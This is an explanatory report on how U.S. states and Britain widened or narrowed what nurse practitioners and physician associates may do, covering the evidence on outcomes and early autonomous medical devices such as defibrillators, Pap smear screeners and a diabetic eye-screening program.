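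The official reason was also one of the lobbyists' main arguments, so we can't tell from the record whether the reason itself or the lobbying decided the matter. But the department had been willing to include nurse anesthetists in May, and the supply of anesthesiologists probably did not change much between then and December, so organized opposition very likely mattered. Either way, agreement that the nurses were competent was not enough to free them from supervision.

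### The bargains

State bills often passed with a transition-to-practice period attached. Connecticut, for example, requires at least three years and at least 2,000 hours of collaboration with a physician before a nurse practitioner may work independently. These periods address the objection about training hours by adding more hours. They place little burden on the experienced nurses who lobby for the bills, since most of it falls on later graduates. The required periods vary so much between states that legislators probably bargained over the number more than they derived it from evidence. If some physicians barely supervise, some of the required hours will involve little supervision. Dillender and colleagues add that employers may hesitate to train a nurse who can leave once the period ends.

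Other bargains gave physicians a say in regulation in return for looser supervision. A West Virginia proposal would have let some nurses prescribe without a formal agreement with a particular physician, according to National Law Review, but it would also have placed some of them under the state's medical boards. FTC staff criticized the medical board oversight because it would give one profession power over its competitors. In a milder arrangement, the nursing and medical boards regulate nurse practitioners jointly, as Virginia's did in the 2010s.

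When nurses in South Carolina sought independence in 2015, the state medical association responded with a bill to put nursing under the medical board's direct oversight. The medical association's bill failed, but Kopanos told Open Philanthropy that it had also stalled the nurses' bill.

Passing a law did not always change practice at once. Illinois's law took effect in January 2018, but the state needed another year and a half to finish the rules nurses had to follow to use it.

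### What changed after reform

Most studies of these laws compare changes in states that loosened them with changes in other states over the same years. This is better than simply comparing a state with looser laws, such as Oregon, with a stricter one, such as Georgia. But states chose when to loosen their laws, so other events around the same time may explain part of the difference.

*Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2014), the best-known price study, examined well-child visits, the routine checkups that either a doctor or a nurse practitioner can provide. Prices were 3 to 16 percent lower where nurse practitioners had more authority. Nurse practitioners also earned more and physicians less, as the economists' case would predict. The study found no change in infant mortality or malpractice premiums, but both are crude measures of checkup quality.

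A lower price per visit does not always lower spending. AONL's *Study*, a summary from an association of nurse leaders, describes Medicare research finding that nurse practitioners provided more services per patient, at higher cost, in states with full practice authority. Physicians in those states did not provide fewer services, so the nurses seem to have added care. That is good if patients had been going without, but otherwise it is an added expense.

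Dillender and colleagues found that job postings for nurse practitioners rose by about 30 percent, starting two years after a law changed, while postings for primary care physicians and physician assistants stayed the same. Nurse practitioners earned more, and some moved from hospitals to outpatient clinics or into business for themselves. But their total number did not grow, probably because training a new one takes years. The researchers treat the postings as a test of physicians' warnings, reasoning that employers would not want more of these nurses if they really needed oversight. Employers are less reliable judges than this assumes, because a clinic would notice lawsuits and angry patients but could easily miss a cancer that its staff diagnosed a year late, and it saves the cost of oversight either way.

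The evidence on where nurse practitioners work is inconsistent. McMichael, in *Beyond Physicians*, found about 60 percent more nurse practitioners in areas with few physicians after states relaxed their laws. That is hard to reconcile with a flat total number of nurse practitioners unless many of them moved, but Markowitz and Adams found that the laws had little effect on most decisions about work, including whether to relocate. Nurse practitioners free of oversight did work longer hours and were more often self-employed. Employers' demand also rose about as much outside shortage areas as inside them, so independence did not specifically direct jobs to the areas whose shortages had been used to justify it.

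Studies of patients' access also have conflicting results. Dillender and colleagues cite Traczynski and Udalova (2018), who found more checkups and less emergency room use after reform, and Smith (2022), who found no change in the number of patients nurse practitioners saw at primary care practices. Fitzpatrick, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Variations in Nurse Practitioner full practice authority in the United States*, sought clearer evidence from Connecticut, Maryland and Minnesota, where the law had changed abruptly. In their simplest analysis, primary care visits to nurse practitioners rose by 2.7 percentage points, a weakly significant result. With full controls, the rise was 1 point and could easily be due to chance. Emergency room use and patients' ability to manage daily activities barely differed. The article's highlights nevertheless include the claim that independence "boosts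 access, utilization, and patient outcomes".

The findings on mental health are more persuasive. Alexander and Schnell (2019), whose work Dillender and colleagues summarize, found that after reform people reported better mental health and fewer died of causes related to mental illness. The improvement was larger in places and groups that physicians had traditionally underserved, as would be expected if nurses helped mainly by treating people who had previously gone untreated.

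Lawsuits and disciplinary records show little sign of the increase in harm that opponents had predicted. Markowitz and Smith, in *Nurse Practitioner Scope of Practice and Patient Harm*, found no increase in malpractice payouts or disciplinary reports against nurse practitioners after they gained full authority. CRICO's *A Comparative Analysis of Nurse Practitioner, Physician Associate, and Physician Malpractice Risk* (2025) covers more than 135,000 malpractice cases from 2012 to 2021. The share involving nurse practitioners and physician assistants did not grow, even though both professions grew. Malpractice records miss injuries that patients never notice, but a large rise in serious harm should have appeared in lawsuits or disciplinary reports.

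Physicians may even have benefited from looser nurse practitioner laws. McMichael (2017), in *The Extraregulatory Effect of Nurse Practitioner Scope-of-Practice Laws on Physician Malpractice Rates*, found that physicians made up to 31 percent fewer malpractice payments in states with such laws. One likely reason is that a supervising doctor can be sued over a nurse's mistake. Doctors who sign off on an AI system's work may come to see a similar legal risk to themselves.

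Another worry was that independent nurse practitioners would leave primary care for riskier specialties. *Scope-of-Practice Laws and the Practice Patterns of Nurse Practitioners and Physician Assistants* (McMichael, 2025) found little evidence of this, apart from some signs of more specialization among nurse practitioners in rural areas. The AMA points instead to Florida, which limits independence to primary care. The AMA's *With expanded scope, where do NPs practice?* cites a survey in which more than half of the independent nurse practitioners whom researchers reached worked outside primary care, many in medical spas and a few in fields such as cardiology. The survey doesn't show where they worked before, so it can't establish that the law caused them to leave primary care, but it does suggest that Florida was not enforcing the limit very well.

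Work can also become riskier without a change of specialty. *The Impact of Nurse Practitioner Autonomy on Patient Sorting and Health Outcomes* (Ahn, 2025) found that after nurse practitioners became independent, patients with several chronic conditions visited them more than they visited physicians. Diagnoses of common chronic diseases also increased, perhaps because nurse practitioners found illnesses that nobody had looked for. These patients are more complicated than most patients in the early trials, and their nurse practitioners are no longer required to have a physician they can call.

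## 2020 to 2026: pandemic waivers, stronger studies and a British reversal

Within weeks of COVID-19 reaching the United States in early 2020, governors suspended rules that nurses had been trying to repeal for decades. Feyereisen and Puro, in *Seventeen states enacted executive orders expanding advanced practice nurses’ scopes of practice*, counted the states that acted in the first 21 days. Ziemann, Strasser and colleagues (2021) found that 80 percent of governors issued orders that widened scope of practice or made it easier for clinicians licensed elsewhere to work. But few of the states with the tightest rules for nurses and physician assistants widened what those clinicians could do, so the waivers were mostly absent where they would have made the most difference.

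Some orders suspended collaborative agreements completely, while others did so only for certain jobs, settings or patients, according to *APRN Legislative Updates* (Livanos, 2026), a briefing from the nursing boards' national council. Medicare suspended its own rule on supervising nurse anesthetists from March 2020 until the federal emergency ended in May 2023.

The federal health department went further for pharmacists. A 2005 law, the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act, lets the health secretary decide who may give tests, drugs and vaccines in an emergency, regardless of state law. In April 2020 the department used it to let pharmacists order and give COVID-19 tests, and in August to let them vaccinate children as young as three. In December 2024 it extended the authority for COVID-19 tests and for COVID-19 and flu vaccines to the end of 2029, more than six years after the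 emergency ended. The extension did not cover other childhood vaccines.

### What the waivers showed

The waivers have an advantage as a natural experiment because the pandemic, rather than lobbying, determined when the rules changed. But the pandemic also changed which patients sought care and how they got it, so researchers could not easily separate the effect of removing supervision from the effect of moving many appointments online.

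*Evaluating the Impact of Executive Orders Lifting Restrictions* (Martin, Buck and Zhong, 2023) reports the largest survey of nurses about the waivers. The study was done for the same national council, which favors independence. The survey went to advanced practice nurses in 27 states in the winter of 2020 to 2021 and got 16,699 replies, a response rate of 14 percent. Of the nurses with a collaborative agreement, 38.5 percent reported that their state had waived some restrictions, and 38.7 percent of those said the waiver had affected their care of patients. So only about 15 percent of nurses with an agreement reported both a waiver and an effect. The effects they mentioned most often were having more time with patients, covering a wider area and taking on new patients. Nurses in rural areas and in clinics run by nurses were more likely to notice an effect.

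Employers are part of the reason so few did. AONL's *Researchers find practice barriers persist despite APRN oversight waivers* describes a Vanderbilt University study in which workplace procedures kept most of Tennessee's advanced practice nurses from using their new freedom. In the national survey, 14 percent of the nurses with a collaborative agreement worked in states that did not require one. Hospitals had responded similarly when governors opted out of the Medicare anesthesia rule.

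Martin and colleagues also checked disciplinary records and found no increase in cases against advanced practice nurses in 2021. This is only mildly reassuring, because a board can take a long time to act on a complaint and the records stop at the end of 2021. The records also combine states that had waived their rules with states that had nothing to waive.

Most of the waivers lapsed. By the time of the 2023 study, only Massachusetts had written its waiver into permanent law. New Jersey's was still in force in January 2026, when Governor Murphy ended the state of emergency as he left office. That gave nurses 30 days to find a physician and sign an agreement, some of them for the first time. His successor, Mikie Sherrill, extended the waiver to April 2 and signed a replacement law on March 30. The governor's announcement describes the law as making independence permanent for some of these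 nurses (State of New Jersey, 2026).

The nurses got back only part of what they had under the waiver. To practice without an agreement, they now need more than 5,000 hours of advanced practice and must work in primary or behavioral care. The law excludes general obstetrics and elective cosmetic services. The original bill covered all advanced practice nurses after 24 months or 2,400 hours. ASA (2026) credits the state's anesthesiologists with getting nurse anesthetists removed from it.

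The New Jersey Legislature's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate, No. 2996* (2026) cites surveys in which over 45 percent of the state's advanced practice nurses said they had worked without the restrictions. It also states that nobody had reported an adverse incident involving those nurses. Six years of care by so many clinicians cannot have been free of adverse incidents, so the lack of reports mostly shows that nobody was collecting them.

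### The count in 2026

In 2017, 22 states gave nurse practitioners full practice authority, according to *Barriers to Practice and the Impact on Health Care*. Daily Nurse put the number at 26 in April 2022, after New York and Kansas changed their laws. By July 2026 it had grown by only one state, to 27 plus Washington, DC, according to *Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state* (Cortigiano, 2026), which used the nurse practitioners' association's figures.

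The count was also 27 in the New Jersey bill before it passed, so the new law does not seem to have added to it. AANP counts only states whose laws free all nurse practitioners, which helps explain why its figure is lower than McMichael and Markowitz's 32.

Wisconsin allowed advanced practice registered nurses (APRNs) to practice without physicians through a compromise. Governor Tony Evers vetoed bills in 2022 and 2024, then signed one in August 2025 that took effect in September 2026. *Wisconsin lets APRNs practice without physicians* (Reynolds, 2026) describes the terms. A nurse needs 3,840 hours of clinical work as a registered nurse, then another 3,840 in an advanced role with a physician or dentist immediately available, and each stage must last at least two years. Outside hospital settings, nurses who use invasive techniques to treat pain must still work with a pain specialist. The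 state medical society had opposed the earlier bills but became neutral after legislators added the longer supervision and the limits on pain treatment.

Under Wisconsin's new law, nurse practitioners may still need a physician to bill Medicare. Medicare covers their services only when they collaborate with a physician, and lawyers quoted by Reynolds could not say whether the federal agency would accept the new law as meeting that condition. The lawyers advised clinics to revise their collaborative agreements but not to cancel them yet.

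Federal money is also pushing states toward looser rules. New Jersey and Tennessee have promised full practice authority in their applications to a $50 billion rural health program. New Jersey could lose some of its award if it has not kept that promise by the end of 2027, and a law that covers only some nurses may not be enough. In spring 2026, Florida legislators were considering dropping the state's primary care limit, and a Missouri committee had approved a bill to end collaborative agreements for three of the four kinds of advanced practice nurses. A bill in Congress would repeal Medicare's supervision rule for nurse anesthetists.

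Bills in the opposite direction are common too. Missouri's Senate Bill 1672 would let other professionals do work that counts as medicine only if a physician stays actively involved with each patient. It had not received a hearing by the spring. Livanos calls such bills retaliatory because they tend to appear in states where nurses are asking for more authority. A Utah bill originally required 6,000 hours of experience as a registered nurse before anyone could become a nurse practitioner. Legislators cut the requirement to 2,000 hours and then removed it, and the law they passed instead gave nurse anesthetists the power to prescribe.

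### What happens when a nurse practitioner treats the patient

The Veterans Affairs rule of December 2016 gave researchers a better experiment than the pandemic did. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen 2022, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2026) used it to compare nurse practitioners with physicians in emergency departments. The study examined about 1.1 million daytime visits to 44 departments between January 2017 and January 2020, in which patients saw one of 156 nurse practitioners or 1,348 physicians.

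Departments tended to give the nurses easier cases, so their patients were younger and had fewer other illnesses. In a simple comparison that ignores these differences, the nurses' patients stayed for 120 minutes and cost $813 on average, compared with 175 minutes and $978 for the physicians' patients. Fewer of the nurses' patients later had a preventable hospitalization, meaning an admission that good earlier care can usually prevent.

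To get around this, Chan and Chen used the staff schedule. Departments set it months ahead, so the number of nurse practitioners on duty on a given Tuesday has nothing to do with who falls ill that day. It does affect whom a patient sees. Each additional nurse practitioner on duty raised a patient's chance of being treated by one by about 19 percentage points. The researchers compared patients who came to the same department in the same year and month, and at the same times of the week and day, but met different numbers of nurse practitioners. Economists call the number on duty an instrument, and the calculation is essentially a division:

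effect of a nurse practitioner = (change in outcome per extra nurse on duty) ÷ (change in the share of patients whom nurses treat)

For example, if an extra nurse on duty raises preventable hospitalizations among all the day's patients by about 0.05 percentage points, dividing by 0.19 gives an increase of roughly 0.25 points for the patients whose clinician changed.

This method works only if the nurses on duty affect patients solely by treating them. In Chan and Chen's tests of this assumption, patients' age, illnesses and vital signs did not vary with the schedule, and neither did the measured quality of the physicians on duty. Patients who arrived before the nurses' shifts began, and so almost always saw a physician, did no better or worse when nurses later came on duty. The researchers also adjusted for 256 different combinations of patient characteristics. Their estimates barely changed,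 whereas the difference in the simple comparison shrank a lot.

The corrected results favor physicians on average, but they depend on how sick the patient is:

| Effect of seeing a nurse practitioner | All patients | Most complex quarter | Most severe 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | 11 percent longer | 28 percent longer | 99 percent longer |
| Cost of emergency care | 7 percent higher | 12 percent higher | 25 percent higher |
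| Preventable hospitalization within 30 days | 0.25 points higher | No significant change | 3 points lower |

The average patient treated by a nurse practitioner stayed 18 minutes longer and cost $66 more. Preventable hospitalizations rose by 20 percent of the average rate, or one extra admission for every 400 patients. Deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. About 1.2 percent of patients died, and the confidence interval runs from a death rate 0.34 percentage points lower under nurse practitioners to one 0.11 points higher, so the study can't rule out a modest difference either way.

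The study found a smaller gap for simpler patients in time and money, but preventable hospitalizations rose significantly among the less complex patients and not among the most complex. The usual summary from people on both sides, that the gap is smaller for simpler patients, is therefore only partly right. Chan and Chen's likely explanation is that nurse practitioners were much more cautious with very sick patients, while with simpler patients they took fewer precautions and missed more. They admitted the most severe group 26 percentage points more often, and a patient who is already in the hospital is less likely to come back needing a bed. The result is evidence against the assumption, made by lawmakers who loosen the rules for easy cases first, that little can go wrong with them.

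The nurses also asked specialists for advice 11 percent more often than the average and ordered more CT scans and X-rays. They prescribed fewer opioids, which are more dangerous to prescribe by mistake than to withhold, and more antibiotics, which are more dangerous to withhold. Even so, more of their patients came back with infections. Among more experienced clinicians, who had seen roughly 100 more cases of the same diagnosis, the gap in length of stay was about half as large, but the gap in preventable hospitalizations was no smaller.

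Individual clinicians differed far more than the two professions did. Chan and Chen added up each patient's costs for emergency care, admission and preventable hospitalization, and estimated how much each clinician raised or lowered the total. A physician one standard deviation more expensive than average raised it by 21 percent, while the average gap between the professions was under 7 percent. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner had lower patient costs than a randomly chosen physician 38 percent of the time. This measure covers only costs, so it does not show that 38 percent of nurse practitioners get better results for their patients. The departments paid physicians about twice as much as nurse practitioners, but within each profession they did not pay the better performers more or send them harder cases.

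### The argument over the study

Nursing organizations objected as soon as the working paper appeared. Brooks (2023), in *Organizations Take Issue with Data Regarding Nurse Practitioner Care in the ED*, reports that they criticized it for covering only 156 nurse practitioners, lacking peer review and contradicting its own unadjusted figures. Brooks wrongly describes the research as coming from a single emergency department.

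Most of these objections have not held up. The study has since gone through peer review. The nurses' unadjusted results look good because their patients were healthier. Chan and Chen also got similar results when they repeated the analysis on a larger sample of 110 departments, 491 nurse practitioners and 2.2 million visits.

The objection that the findings may not apply elsewhere is harder to answer. The patients were veterans, 91 percent of them men, and missing something in emergency medicine has unusually serious consequences. Chan himself told the AMA in an interview that the results might not carry over to primary care (Smith, *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*). Another study of veterans, by Currie and Zhang (2025), found that nurse practitioners and physician assistants in primary care may do no worse than physicians, though most of them worked under supervision.

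The study also doesn't test supervision. It compares patients who saw a nurse practitioner with patients who saw a physician, all in departments that were required to have a physician on duty at all times. Under a supervision requirement, the nurse would still treat the patient, but a physician would sign off or advise. Nobody knows how much of the gap that would close, and Chan listed it among the questions he wants answered next.

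The AMA has nevertheless made the study a centerpiece of its case for physician-led care. *Nurse practitioners’ care linked to 11% longer stays in the ED*, an AMA news story by O'Reilly, opens with the claim that nurse practitioners "increased medical spending by $129 million" in the VA system. The figure is an estimate of what it would cost each year, after savings on wages, to give nurse practitioners a quarter of all VA emergency patients, not an increase that occurred. Before those savings, the estimate is $197 million, with a confidence interval from a saving of $16 million to a cost of $411 million. If nurse practitioners got only the least complex quarter of patients, the net cost would fall to $29 million. The story does mention, in one sentence, that clinicians differ more within each profession than between them.

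The AMA has also increased its funding for the Scope of Practice Partnership. O'Reilly's *8 things we learned about scope creep this year* put that funding at $300,000 in 2023, and in January 2026 the AMA promised $1 million a year. In 2023 its delegates also voted to seek laws allowing only physicians to supervise emergency care.

### The national study

Chan and Chen measured how seeing a nurse practitioner affects a patient, while Fitzpatrick and colleagues tried to measure how granting full practice authority affects a state. These effects can differ because a new law that mostly brings care to people who would otherwise have seen nobody could improve health even where a physician would have done slightly better.

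The national study is too small to show whether this happens. Seven states had changed their law sharply, with no other significant change in the four years before or the two years after, but because of privacy rules on the federal health survey, the researchers could use only three. With full controls, they found a 1-point rise in primary care visits to nurse practitioners, but the confidence interval runs from roughly −2.5 to +4.5 points. The estimate for one of the three states was slightly negative.

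The Charles Koch Foundation and the Diana Davis Spencer Foundation, which generally support free-market causes, paid for the work. It found no visible effect, which fits the surveys of the pandemic waivers and the record of the anesthesia opt-outs. In both cases, changing the law often did not change who treated whom.

### Britain narrows a role

Physician associates in Britain are the counterpart of American physician assistants. Most have a science degree and have completed a two-year postgraduate course. They take histories, examine patients and suggest diagnoses under a doctor's supervision, but they cannot prescribe. The National Health Service (NHS) employed more and more of them to make up for a shortage of doctors, and in its 2023 workforce plan it aimed for 10,000 by the late 2030s, roughly three times as many as it had then.

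Several deaths turned opinion against the plan. Emily Chesterton, 30, saw a physician associate twice at a London general practice in the autumn of 2022 and believed she was seeing a doctor. The associate did not recognize that she had a blood clot, and she died that November. The coroner concluded that she would probably have lived if the practice had sent her straight to a hospital. In 2024 Pamela Marking, 77, died after a physician associate in a Surrey emergency department attributed her symptoms to a nosebleed and sent her home. She had a serious abdominal condition. The coroner in her case warned that the title "physician associate" misled the public.

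Doctors' organizations campaigned hard on these cases. They also had their own grievance, because new physician associates could earn more than new doctors and competed with them for training time. In 2024 the Royal College of General Practitioners voted to oppose any role for physician associates in general practice. That November the health secretary, Wes Streeting, asked Gillian Leng, a physician and former head of the country's health guidelines institute, to review the profession and the smaller profession of anesthesia associates.

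The Leng review appeared in July 2025. Leng found the research on safety limited and inconclusive, and thought it justified neither abolishing the two roles nor leaving them as they were. Doctors' concerns were mostly about diagnosis, particularly of patients with new, undiagnosed symptoms. She therefore recommended that physician associates not see such patients, except under national protocols for specific minor conditions. She also recommended that new graduates spend two years in hospitals before moving to general practice, that each associate have a named doctor as supervisor, and that the title become "physician assistant" so that patients would know whom they were seeing.

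Streeting immediately accepted all the recommendations, and the NHS began telling employers to apply them. The physician associates' union started a legal challenge. The new name spread quickly through the health service, but the old one remained the legal title because changing it requires legislation.

### What makes an expansion reversible

Britain could narrow the role so fast because no statute defined what physician associates could do. Parliament had put them under the doctors' regulator, which began registering them in December 2024, but employers and supervising doctors decided their tasks. One minister, in charge of a health service that employs most of the profession, could change those tasks without a vote. An American governor would need to get a bill through the legislature to do the same to nurse practitioners, against a profession with its own board and decades of lobbying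 experience. New Jersey's waiver was closer to the British arrangement, and an outgoing governor ended it with a month's notice.

An expansion that causes a few shocking errors is easier to reverse than one that makes care slightly worse for everybody, even if the second does more damage in total. Newspapers could report the deaths of Emily Chesterton and Pamela Marking, and a coroner could say what should have happened. The extra preventable hospitalizations in the VA study are probably real, but nobody can identify the patients who had them, because most of the patients who were hospitalized would have been anyway.

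Reversal also gets harder as more people depend on the new arrangement. By 2026 many New Jersey nurses had worked for six years without an agreement, and their patients could have lost their usual clinician overnight, so Sherrill delayed the deadline and the legislature hurried. The rural health money is another obstacle. Livanos reports that nurses' supporters now answer rollback bills by warning that the state could lose federal funds. An AI system that had been renewing a state's prescriptions for six years would have similar defenders, though one working under a regulator's temporary permission would still be easy to stop.

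Evidence that arrives after an expansion has rarely changed a law. In the four years since Chan and Chen's working paper came out, no state is known to have withdrawn full practice authority because of it. Indiana in 2023 and Virginia in 2024 passed laws requiring a physician on site in emergency departments, but the VA departments it studied already had one, so the paper can't show that this helps. Britain reversed course because of coroners' findings and doctors' testimony, along with research that Leng herself considered inconclusive, and it did so mostly by instructing employers. New Jersey's legislators cited experience under the waiver to support keeping much of it, and the absence of reported problems was enough for them.

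## 1990s to 2026: the first medical machines allowed to decide without a clinician

While nurses and optometrists spent decades lobbying legislatures, a few machines began making medical decisions with much less resistance. Automated defibrillators decide whether a collapsed person needs an electric shock. Other machines have filed Pap smears that no human had read and screened people with diabetes for eye disease without a doctor looking at the images. The device makers mainly had to convince the FDA, which wanted error rates for the one task each device performed.

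### Defibrillators

In ventricular fibrillation, a common cause of sudden cardiac arrest, the heart quivers and stops pumping blood. A shock can restore a normal beat, but it has to come within minutes. A shock doesn't help a heart with no electrical activity and can harm one that is beating normally, so someone has to identify the rhythm first. Physicians using early defibrillators did this by reading a tracing, and nurses and paramedics later learned to do it too.

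An automated external defibrillator (AED) identifies the heart rhythm itself. The user sticks two pads on the patient's chest, and a program determines whether a shock can treat the rhythm. If it can, most models charge and prompt the user to press a button. Otherwise the button does nothing. These models would satisfy a law that only required a human to trigger each shock, but the user needs no medical judgment and cannot overrule a decision not to shock.

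Developers can test the program on recorded rhythms that experts have already classified. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the American Heart Association set goals for these tests in 1997. A program should recognize more than 90 percent of ventricular fibrillation and withhold the shock in more than 99 percent of normal rhythms. The second goal is stricter because a bystander may attach the pads to someone who has only fainted.

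Researchers could also check the devices' decisions after real emergencies. *Performance and error analysis of automated external defibrillator use* (MacDonald et al., 2001) covered cardiac arrests in Boston from 1995 to 1997. After each one, the researchers downloaded the heart rhythms and the device's response from its memory, and a paramedic and a physician reviewed them. Few supervisors of nurse practitioners have had such a complete record of what the nurse saw and decided.

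*Outcomes of rapid defibrillation by security officers after cardiac arrest in casinos* (Valenzuela, Roe and colleagues, 2000) is the best-known early study of lay users. Security officers learned to use AEDs, which were placed so that an officer could give a shock within about three minutes of a collapse. The officers used them on 105 people in ventricular fibrillation, and 56 (53 percent) survived to leave the hospital. When someone saw the collapse, 74 percent of patients survived if the shock came within three minutes and 49 percent if it came later. Paramedics took almost ten minutes on average to arrive.

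Only about 5 percent of people with cardiac arrest survived at the time, even with CPR, according to MD+DI's *Matters of the Heart*. The comparison favors the casinos, since the 5 percent includes people whose rhythm no shock could treat, and few places have as many cameras and guards. The study also had no control group. But the link between speed and survival, and the ten minutes paramedics took to arrive, made it hard to argue that patients should wait for a professional.

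*Public-Access Defibrillation and Survival after Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Hallstrom, Ornato and colleagues, 2004) reports a randomized trial with about 19,000 volunteers in 993 places such as shopping malls and apartment complexes. Volunteers in some places, chosen at random, learned CPR alone, and those in the others also learned to use an AED. Thirty people who had a cardiac arrest in the places with AEDs survived to leave the hospital, compared with 15 in the others (relative risk 2.0, 95 percent confidence interval 1.07 to 3.77). The volunteers gave no inappropriate shocks.

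The trial compared having an AED with having no defibrillator until the ambulance came. Nobody needed to show that the AED's program read heart rhythms as well as a cardiologist, because no cardiologist was going to be there. Nurse practitioners made a similar argument about rural counties without doctors, but opponents could always reply that the state should recruit more doctors. Opponents of AEDs couldn't make that reply, because no state could put a doctor in every shopping mall.

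The law changed before the trial, with the Cardiac Arrest Survival Act, signed in November 2000. The Act protected people who used an AED in an emergency from being sued, except for gross negligence or similar misconduct. It also protected those who bought and maintained the devices, under certain conditions. It did not protect licensed health professionals who used an AED at work, so a passer-by had more legal protection than a nurse on duty.

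In September 2004, a month after the trial appeared, the FDA cleared a Philips home defibrillator as the first for sale without a prescription. The trial was reassuring about safety but much less so about usefulness, since only two of the survivors had collapsed in residential complexes.

### Pap smears

A Pap smear is a slide of cells from the cervix. A cytotechnologist, a laboratory worker trained to spot abnormal cells, traditionally searched the whole slide under a microscope. Most slides are normal, so the work is tedious and people miss abnormal cells.

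The FDA first approved NeoPath's AutoPap system to rescreen Pap smear slides that human readers had already called normal. NeoPath then asked to let the machine read slides first, with some never reaching a person. An FDA advisory panel rejected the idea in September 1996, according to Citeline's *In Brief*, and NeoPath returned with data on about 31,500 slides. The Gray Sheet's *NEOPATH AUTOPAP AUTOMATED PAP SMEAR ANALYZER RECOMMENDED FOR PRIMARY SCREENING* reports that the panel then voted 8 to 0 in favor, with conditions. The FDA approved the new use in May 1998.

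AutoPap scans a slide at several magnifications and scores each field of view for signs of abnormal cells (Pantanowitz, Hornish and Goulart, 2009, *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology*). It combines these scores into a rank between 0 and 1 for the whole slide. The laboratory may report the lowest-ranked slides, up to a quarter of the total, as negative and archive them "without human eyes examining the slide". Cytotechnologists read the rest, knowing each slide's rank.

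*The AutoPap system for primary screening in cervical cytology* (Wilbur, Prey and colleagues, 1998) compared this arrangement with routine practice on the same slides. First, a cytotechnologist read each slide as usual, and a colleague reread a random 10 percent. The slides then went through AutoPap, which sent about 25 percent to the archive, about 75 percent to a cytotechnologist, and the highest-ranking of those for a second look. When the two methods disagreed about a slide, a further review determined the right answer. The comparison covered more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, according to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath’s AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*.

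The AutoPap arm was better at identifying abnormal slides, from doubtful cells to serious precancer, and raised fewer false alarms. *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy* reported that it found 33 percent more abnormalities, including two possible cancers that technicians had missed.

This design has two weaknesses. If both methods called a slide normal, nobody checked further, so the study could show which method missed fewer abnormal slides but not how many both missed. More importantly, it compared whole systems, so AutoPap could have sent some abnormal slides to the archive and still looked good overall by helping people find more of them in the other three-quarters.

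The FDA's conditions limited the damage such errors could do. In *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated* (1998), the agency capped the archive at 25 percent, required a second manual review of at least 15 percent of slides, and excluded slides the laboratory had marked as high risk, such as smears from women with HIV, earlier abnormal results or unexplained bleeding. Like the exemptions states gave nurse practitioners, this one covered a specific task, but the FDA also set a maximum share of cases.

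A British trial later tested the archived slides separately. Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues (2011), in *MAVARIC*, had 48,271 slides read both manually and with machine assistance, using AutoPap's successor for some and a rival system for others. AutoPap's successor marked 22 percent of its slides as needing no further review. Those slides contained only 3.1 percent of the serious precancers that the trial detected. A machine choosing at random would have put about 22 percent of them there. (The trial could count only disease that some reading had picked up, so the real figure may be a little higher.)

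Results were worse for the slides that people read with a machine's help. The machine showed readers the most suspicious fields, and they detected 8 percent fewer serious precancers than readers who searched the whole slide themselves. Most of the misses happened because readers failed to recognize abnormal cells the machine had shown them. They also found the work more monotonous. Kitchener's team recommended against assisted reading but judged the machine very reliable at filing slides on its own. Filing was the easier task, since the machine filed only the slides it ranked as easiest. Still, requiring a human in every decision would have eliminated this unassisted filing, the part of the system that worked best.

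The FDA's 1998 decision let one maker remove human review from some slides, but it did not lead the rest of the industry to do the same. Hologic's rival imaging system still requires a cytotechnologist or pathologist to check selected fields on every slide (Hologic, 2023).

### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes get the recommended eye exams. IDx-DR lets a primary care clinic do the screening. A staff member photographs the back of each eye, and the program reports whether the patient has more than mild disease.

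Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the system in 2017 on 900 people with no previous diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Existing clinic staff who had never photographed an eye ran the machine after four hours of training. Their inexperience mattered because an almost identical system had found 97 percent of cases in a laboratory test but would do worse with a beginner's photographs.

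The reference standard was deliberately based on better images than the program received. Certified photographers took stereoscopic pictures that covered more than twice as much of the retina as the program's images did, and also scanned its thickness. Three experts at a reading center in Wisconsin graded each set of photographs without seeing the program's output and decided by majority vote.

Before the trial, the researchers agreed on two sets of thresholds with input from the FDA. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative.

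| | Minimum the trial had to exceed | Goal | Result (95 percent confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75 percent | 85 percent | 87.2 percent (81.8 to 91.2) |
| Specificity | 77.5 percent | 82.5 percent | 90.7 percent (88.3 to 92.7) |

To succeed, the trial had to show with statistical confidence that both sensitivity and specificity were above the minimum, and it did so easily. The abstract makes a stronger claim, that sensitivity exceeded 85 percent and specificity exceeded 82.5 percent. The specificity claim is well supported. The best estimate of sensitivity is also above 85 percent, but its confidence interval extends down to 81.8 percent, so the true figure could be below 85.

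Abràmoff founded the company that made the program and paid for the trial. To guard against this conflict of interest, an outside firm locked the software before the first patient and kept the results from the company until the trial ended.

The program missed 25 of the 198 people who had more than mild disease and wrongly flagged 65 of the 621 who didn't. About one in 23 of the people it cleared therefore had more than mild disease, although the researchers had recruited extra high-risk patients, which raises that proportion. The program flagged all 16 people with the most advanced form for referral to a specialist. Anyone it cleared would be due for another test in a year.

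The trial tested the program against a threshold chosen in advance, not against doctors. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly detected 33, 34 or 73 percent of cases by the same grading scale. Those studies involved other patients in other places, so the comparison is rough at best, but the FDA did not require a better one. Trials of nurses, by contrast, tested whether they were as good as doctors. It is much easier to test whether a program meets a threshold, and most of the argument is over once a regulator has settled on one.

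The program looks for only one disease, while an eye doctor seeing the same patient might notice others. The program did not flag six of the 11 people in the trial who had enlarged optic cups, a possible sign of glaucoma. The researchers estimated that about two of those six had glaucoma. A patient who hears "negative" could easily think that nothing is wrong with their eyes.

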